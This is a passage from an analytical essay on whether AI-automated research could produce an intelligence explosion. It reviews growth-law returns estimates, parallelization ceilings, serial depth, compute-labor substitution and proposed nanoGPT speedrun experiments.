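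In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. An r below 1 in software alone therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. Adding chips would strengthen the loop greatly, since Forethought reports historical r values of about 5 to 7 for computer hardware. Spreading labor over more fields also avoids some of the crowding in software research, but factories take years to build.

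Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, don't assume full automation. They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(effect of better algorithms on finding more) + (effect of capability on finding algorithms) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

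In the basic law, the first term is 1 − β, so if the product is λ, the condition becomes λ > β, as before. Coordination costs would enter the model by changing how much capability helps in finding algorithms.

On current data, the condition is met only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises AI research productivity by at least 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and is rising. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain per point would multiply productivity by 2.4, compared with 4 for a 15 percent gain. The 9 percent estimate relies on gains reported by engineers, who have overestimated such gains before, so the true figure may be lower. On this evidence, AI progress in September 2026 was faster than before but not yet self-sustaining.

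Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold in a different way. R is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI. Adding researchers speeds up progress but doesn't change R, so again, faster research doesn't by itself lead to an intelligence explosion.

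Burtsev also includes the delay before an improved model can help build its successor. However many researchers a company has, a gain can't grow faster than at the rate

ln(R) / delay

If R is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the effect of an improvement takes at least 23 months to double. In that case, shortening the delay would help more than adding copies. Improvements can also spread between companies, so the industry can pass the threshold even if no single company does.

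### Extrapolating beyond the data

The main weakness of all these models is that they extrapolate far beyond their data. Jones's law described economies in which research effort and productivity grew by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve growth of several orders of magnitude in a few years. Ho and Whitfill think the law may be badly wrong in those conditions, and Chan and colleagues list the same concern.

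Even within the historical range, the choice of which researchers to count can move r across the threshold. Counting only specialists gives a lower r, because in a young field their number starts near zero and so grows much faster than the number of people in related fields. But language models also use ideas from computer vision, and nobody knows how much of that research to include.

Ho and Whitfill's second method uses OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025 as the input instead of papers. In their units, software improved at 1.1 a year, while computing power grew at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. Giving computing power two thirds of the weight, the combined input grew at about 1.15, which makes r about 0.96. That may be too low, because OpenAI also benefited from outside research that probably grew more slowly. But if computing power stopped growing and only labor increased, the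 relevant value would be about a third of 0.96.

The measure of output is uncertain too. Most estimates use training efficiency, which lets a company train a better model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute each copy of the model needs to run. Chan and colleagues assume that both kinds of efficiency increase effective labor proportionally, which they call potentially questionable. The value of r is higher than the estimates suggest if better models are worth more than additional copies, and lower if most of the past gains needed ever larger computers.

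Finally, the law includes no limit on parallelization. It is the same for a thousandfold increase in labor overnight as for one over a century, although a research field has much more time to reorganize in the second case. The law is therefore least reliable for the first months after automation, when the jump in labor would be largest.

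## Models with bottlenecks: limits on parallel work, experiment time and compute

Several models from 2025 and 2026 add limits that the basic growth law leaves out. In some, researchers get in each other's way when there are too many of them. In others, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish or don't have enough chips to run them. A company could solve one of these problems and still run into another.

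### A ceiling that better tools can raise

Trammell proposes a new quantity in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, a paper he summarized for Epoch AI in July 2026. He calls it parallelization technology, and it covers whatever helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and put the results back together. An accurate simulator of a robot factory would be an example, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. Parallelization technology sets the parallelization ceiling, and then

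effective research = the smaller of raw research effort and the ceiling

If a company has a million AI researchers but can use only 50,000 of them productively, its research goes no faster than it would with 50,000.

The ceiling rises as technology improves, so what matters for an explosion is how fast it rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases without putting numbers on them, but the growth law can supply some. Suppose the ceiling grows as A^m, where A is software quality. Once the ceiling is lower than the workforce, the law becomes

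growth rate of A = constant × A^(mλ − β)

and progress accelerates only if m × r is above 1. At an r of 1.4, m has to exceed 0.71, which means that each doubling of software quality has to raise the ceiling by more than 64 percent.

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of software quality | What happens at an r of 1.4 |
|---|---|
| 100 percent or more | The ceiling keeps pace with the AI workforce, and progress explodes as in the basic model |
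| Between 64 and 100 percent | The ceiling lags behind the workforce, and progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| 64 percent | Progress may be faster than before automation, but it settles into ordinary exponential growth |
| Less than 64 percent | Progress slows down over time |

The first three rows are Trammell's cases, and the last follows from the same equation. If the ceiling rises by 80 percent per doubling, the blow-up takes about twice as long as it would without a ceiling, given the same starting pace. The ceiling has to rise faster when r is lower. An explosion requires it to rise by more than 78 percent per doubling at an r of 1.2, and by more than 44 percent at 1.9. If r is below 1 to begin with, there can be no explosion, however fast the ceiling rises.

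Nobody has measured m. Trammell thinks research has usually been limited by a shortage of researchers, not of ways to use them. If so, historical estimates of r don't measure the ceiling, because past research didn't reach it. Trammell's version of the objection from scale therefore avoids counting coordination costs twice.

Cursor's redesigns, which took it from 20 agents to hundreds, suggest that better tools can quickly raise the number of agents that can work in parallel. But a bad design is easy to improve, and the next tenfold increase may be much harder. Raising that number is itself a research problem, as Trammell notes, so it is subject to the same limits as other research.

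*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a more gradual limit than a hard ceiling. A growing population of AI researchers would take on the most easily divided tasks first. Each further task would be harder to divide, so the exponent λ would fall as the workforce grows. This seems more realistic to me than a sudden stop, and it would mean that a λ measured on ten agents is too high for a million.

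### Serial depth

One reason for the ceiling is that researchers have to coordinate. The other is that some steps in an experiment can't start until earlier ones have finished. Trammell calls the length of the longest chain of such steps "serial depth".

Training a model, for example, involves steps that must happen in order. The model processes some text, adjusts its weights, and then processes more text with the new weights. If a run needs 100,000 adjustments and each takes at least a second, the run takes at least about 28 hours, no matter how many chips the company owns. If a project needs ten such runs, each designed using the results of the one before, it takes at least about 12 days.

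Researchers cannot avoid waiting for results by trying everything at once, because there are too many possibilities. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and that storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to use earlier results to decide what to try next. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some computational problems, such as predicting certain physical systems, are also inherently serial, so parallel hardware can speed them up only so far.

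*The Novelty Bottleneck* compares Amdahl's law with a more optimistic rule from John Gustafson, who observed in 1988 that people with more processors usually tackle bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. An AI company could likewise run a thousand experiments this week instead of one. It would learn far more, but it still couldn't start experiments that depend on the results until the week was over.

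### How long each generation takes

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers the same kind of delay for the whole feedback loop. Its generation time is the time from one improvement in AI to the next improvement that it makes possible. The usual equations treat the loop as continuous, which in effect assumes that the generation time is zero.

With a real delay, AI can reach infinite capability at a finite date only if it goes around the loop infinitely many times before then, which is possible if the loops get shorter fast enough. If the first loop takes a year and each takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years. But if the loops shorten more slowly, with the second taking half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand loops take about 7.5 years, a million take about 14.4, and the total keeps growing without limit.

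Any minimum generation time rules out a true singularity, however much each loop achieves. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. He gives examples of loops that last seconds (redesigning the software around a fixed model), months (a better way to pretrain) and decades (a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines). The shortest loops cover only a small part of AI research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon.

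Progress could still be very fast even if research loops can't get shorter than some minimum length. If every loop takes a month and doubles the quality of the software, software improves about 4,000-fold in a year. Growth could keep accelerating if each loop brought a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord finds it quite plausible that each loop would bring the same percentage gain. In that case, progress would speed up while the loops were getting shorter, then continue as a very fast exponential until it approached some limit on the technology. For governments and companies, the length of the shortest useful loop probably matters much more than whether growth could in theory become infinite.

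### Shorter experiments and fewer of them

Better algorithms can shorten experiments. If a new method needs half as many training steps to reach the same result, a ten-day test takes five days. Ord discusses a scenario from Forethought in which AI systems keep making training faster, so each new generation arrives sooner than the last. He expects training time to reach some minimum. Companies can use a more efficient method either to train the same model faster or to train a bigger model in the same time.

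Better researchers may also need fewer experiments. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) argues that intelligence lets a researcher learn more from each experiment and run more of them in parallel. If good planning cuts 20 consecutive week-long runs to five, the project takes five weeks instead of 20 on the same chips.

The same page says that thinking a thousand times as fast wouldn't make technology advance a thousand times as fast. It compares research to a shopping trip with two hours of riding a horse and one hour in the store. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast.

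Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's reports, accepts that a bottleneck of this kind will apply to some extent. But in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), he doubts that it would keep AI progress below ten times today's pace. One of his reasons, given in a reply to a commenter, is that more research effort has never become useless in any field of science. This is weak evidence, because the number of researchers in a field has never suddenly grown a thousandfold.

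### Researchers and chips

Compute limits how many experiments a company can run and how large they can be. This limit is separate from serial depth, which determines how long an experiment takes. How much a compute shortage slows research depends on how well researchers can make up for it, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to researchers' pay. If the elasticity is 2, companies use four times as much compute per researcher. If it is 0.5, they use only about 1.4 times as much, because extra chips are of little use without people to plan the experiments.

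The standard formula, with both inputs set to 1 at today's level and given equal weight, is

pace of research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows what happens when labor increases and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
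| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 in a study of American factories. If AI research worked like a factory, even infinitely many perfect researchers could make it only about six times as fast. Davidson considers a maximum speedup below tenfold implausible, since researchers can do things that factory workers can't, such as testing an idea at a small scale or stopping a failed experiment early. He also points out that economists have estimated the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, and that estimates over longer periods are closer to 1 because people find new ways to organize the work.

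His own guess for the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. He says the exact value within this range matters little early in an explosion, while AI labor has grown up to a thousandfold. But in the table, the pace at a thousandfold is already three times as high with an elasticity of 1 as with 0.83.

### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies directly. They collected figures on staff, pay, compute and the price of compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and then looked at how the ratio of compute to staff had changed as prices changed. They got two answers:

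- 2.58 if what matters is the total amount of compute available for research.
- −0.10 if what matters is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest model.

This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate of −0.10 is within the margin of error of zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments achieves nothing.

The two versions give opposite answers because the research input became cheaper in one and more expensive in the other. Suppose that a unit of compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models become 100 times bigger. An experiment at the scale of the largest model then costs ten times as much as before. Over the period, AI companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the input is compute, they bought more of it as it got cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labor. If the input is large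 experiments, they kept paying for them even as the price rose, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

If the elasticity is above 1, an intelligence explosion requires r to exceed 1, as usual. If the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers would produce an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

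Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most of them, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This especially weakens the second estimate, because the number of large experiments is research compute divided by training compute, and the assumption makes that ratio the same for every company in every year. The −0.10 therefore reflects how staff numbers moved with prices and model size, and contains no information about how many large experiments companies ran.

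Davidson also argues against the second version in a way that doesn't depend on these data. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of large experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. If such experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, but it didn't. A commenter replied that each company may still have run as many as before, since companies also spent more.

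### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments are enough or whether experiments must be near the size of the largest models. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. If small experiments are enough, an intelligence explosion would therefore increase both inputs to research, labor and experiments, and fixed compute would be much less of an obstacle. If experiments must be near the size of the largest models, better algorithms don't let the company run more of them, because the efficiency gain applies equally to the largest models and the experiments.

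Evidence is mixed on whether small experiments show which algorithms will help large models. Muon, an optimizer (a method for adjusting a model's weights), came out of the nanoGPT speedrun, where people train a model of just 124 million parameters. METR reports that the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later used it. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that new algorithms bring larger efficiency gains the more compute a model uses. In the research behind this finding, Gundlach and co-authors accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. A company that judged those algorithms by small tests alone would have missed most of their value, though it might have noticed that the benefit grew with the size of the test, and extrapolated.

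Better extrapolation from small experiments could therefore overcome the limit, but only if it keeps improving. Whitfill and Wu show that being able to learn from experiments at a fixed fraction of full size, say a thousandth, gives a company more useful experiments but doesn't change the condition for an explosion. AI researchers would have to keep learning from smaller and smaller experiments, at a ten-thousandth of full size and then a hundred-thousandth.

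### Dividing the returns by three

Ho and Whitfill made a simpler calculation that lies between these extremes. They assumed an elasticity of exactly 1, so that compute never blocks progress completely. Research effort is then

effort = compute^(2/3) × labor^(1/3)

where the exponents follow from their estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. If compute is fixed and AI labor doubles, effort rises by only 26 percent. Cutting r to a third lowers their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63. At those values, there is no software intelligence explosion.

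Dividing every published r by three would be wrong, since Forethought's 1.2 already accounts for a fixed number of chips. The calculation also treats compute, rather than the number of experiments, as the input. If each doubling of efficiency doubled both labor and the number of useful experiments, effort would double and the original r would apply. A realistic figure probably lies in between, depending on how far small experiments can replace large ones.

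### Tasks that AI cannot do

A company may also have plenty of chips and AI researchers but still depend on people for some tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models when this dependence would stop an intelligence explosion. In the model, an explosion requires gains in both efficiency and capability. Without capability gains, progress is eventually limited by how fast people can do the remaining tasks. Capability gains alone would spread the same amount of AI labor over more and more tasks.

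Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and AI labor is unlimited. All the people then move to the remaining 10 percent. If no task can substitute for another, research capacity rises at most tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. If tasks can substitute for each other to the limited degree the paper assumes in its baseline, an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the maximum is about 370-fold.

The paper calculates a separate r for each kind of progress, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. The capability r is 3.45, based on METR's measurements of how quickly AI has moved on to longer tasks. The efficiency r is 1.07, because efficiency grew at 0.92 a year while research labor grew at 0.86. Both values were above 1 in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs over their plausible ranges.

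As the paper warns, the 49 percent is not a probability of an explosion. The four estimates behind the 0.92 range from 0.09 to 1.17, and using each one alone would give values of the efficiency r from 0.1 to 1.4. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which would make an explosion less likely, and AI with better research judgment than any human, which would make one more likely.

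Other economists agree that the speed of automation is decisive. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. In a working paper, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones of the growth law) says the main things to measure in any field are the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity on them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

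### What human software projects have in common with this

We can compare these limits with those of software projects by imagining one AI researcher that does all the work and thinks a million times as fast as a person.

| Limit | Would the lone researcher face it? | Counterpart in human software projects |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Coordination cost and Brooks's law |
| Waiting for experiments | Yes | Debugging, where one fault may hide the next |
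| Compute | Yes | Hardly any |
| Tasks only people can do | Yes | Decisions that only the customer can make |

Only the coordination part of Trammell's ceiling matches the limit on software projects. In both research and software, workers have to divide a job, keep each other informed and merge the results, and better tools help. Evidence from software teams and teams of AI agents is directly relevant to this part, but software projects provide little evidence about duplicated discoveries.

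Amdahl's law describes both the delays in a software project and the wait for AI experiments, but the causes differ. Programmers mostly wait for people to think, talk and type, all of which AI could do much faster, whereas the chips determine how long a training run takes. The minimum project times that Putnam found in the 1970s are therefore not evidence of how long AI experiments have to take.

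The compute limit has even less to do with Brooks. A software company that hires another programmer can buy another computer for a small fraction of the salary, so its teams seldom compete for machines. If AI research runs short of chips, it will be because experiments need a lot of compute, and large software projects aren't evidence for that.

### Testing the ceiling with more agents

Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training nanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed time. At some group size, additional agents would mostly duplicate each other's work. The experimenters could then improve the agents' coordination tools and measure how much that size changes, which would be a first step towards estimating m.

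As with Agensh, the time each team takes to reach the same score would be a better measure than its final score. Varying the number of agents and the number of chips separately would also help.

METR estimates that each further 1 percent improvement in the nanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor, which gives a way to convert agents' gains into the human effort they would replace. In METR's preliminary runs, which cost more than $10,000, people became cheaper than agents once the budget passed a threshold between $0 and $3,000.

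No one has published the full test, but Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives an idea of the cost. Two coding agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. They made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 chip-hours and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Comparing teams of one, ten, 100 and 1,000 agents would cost far more, though an AI company could easily afford it.

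### Which records could people have found at the same time?

Trammell also proposes studying the history of the speedrun itself. Two improvements are separable if each helps just as much without the other. Two teams could have found separable improvements at the same time. If the second improvement works only after the first is in place, they probably had to be found in that order.

METR counted 77 training-speed records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. Suppose the longest chain of records, each depending on the one before, contained ten records. Then even unlimited researchers would have needed about ten rounds of experiments to get from the first record to the last. If nearly all the records were independent of each other, a large enough group could have found most of them in one or two rounds.

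METR's descriptions include both kinds. One record lowered a "softcap", a limit on the model's output values, from 30 to 15, and a later one sped up a calculation that uses the softcap. Neither would have made sense before someone had added a softcap. By contrast, many of the early records used techniques from published papers and existing libraries. METR credits these imported ideas with a 6.7-fold speedup, ideas adapted from elsewhere with a 3-fold speedup, and ideas invented in the contest with a 1.6-fold speedup. So a well-read team could perhaps have made much of the early progress in parallel, except where it had to wait for an outside library to be released.

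Checking this properly would require training the model with different combinations of changes. The 77 records form 2,926 possible pairs. If every run took 45 minutes on eight chips, as the original did, testing each pair once would take about 18,000 chip-hours, not much more than Prime Intellect used. Detecting small effects would require repeated runs, and some changes may matter only in groups of three or more.

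The history leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show how much effort people wasted or duplicated. Because a record run now takes under a minute and a half, neither test would reveal much about research that depends on month-long training runs. An experimenter could imitate such long runs by making the agents wait a day for every result. To test the compute limit, Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly giving researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest checking how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. This second test is the hardest for outsiders, because a convincing answer requires training at least a few models at full size.
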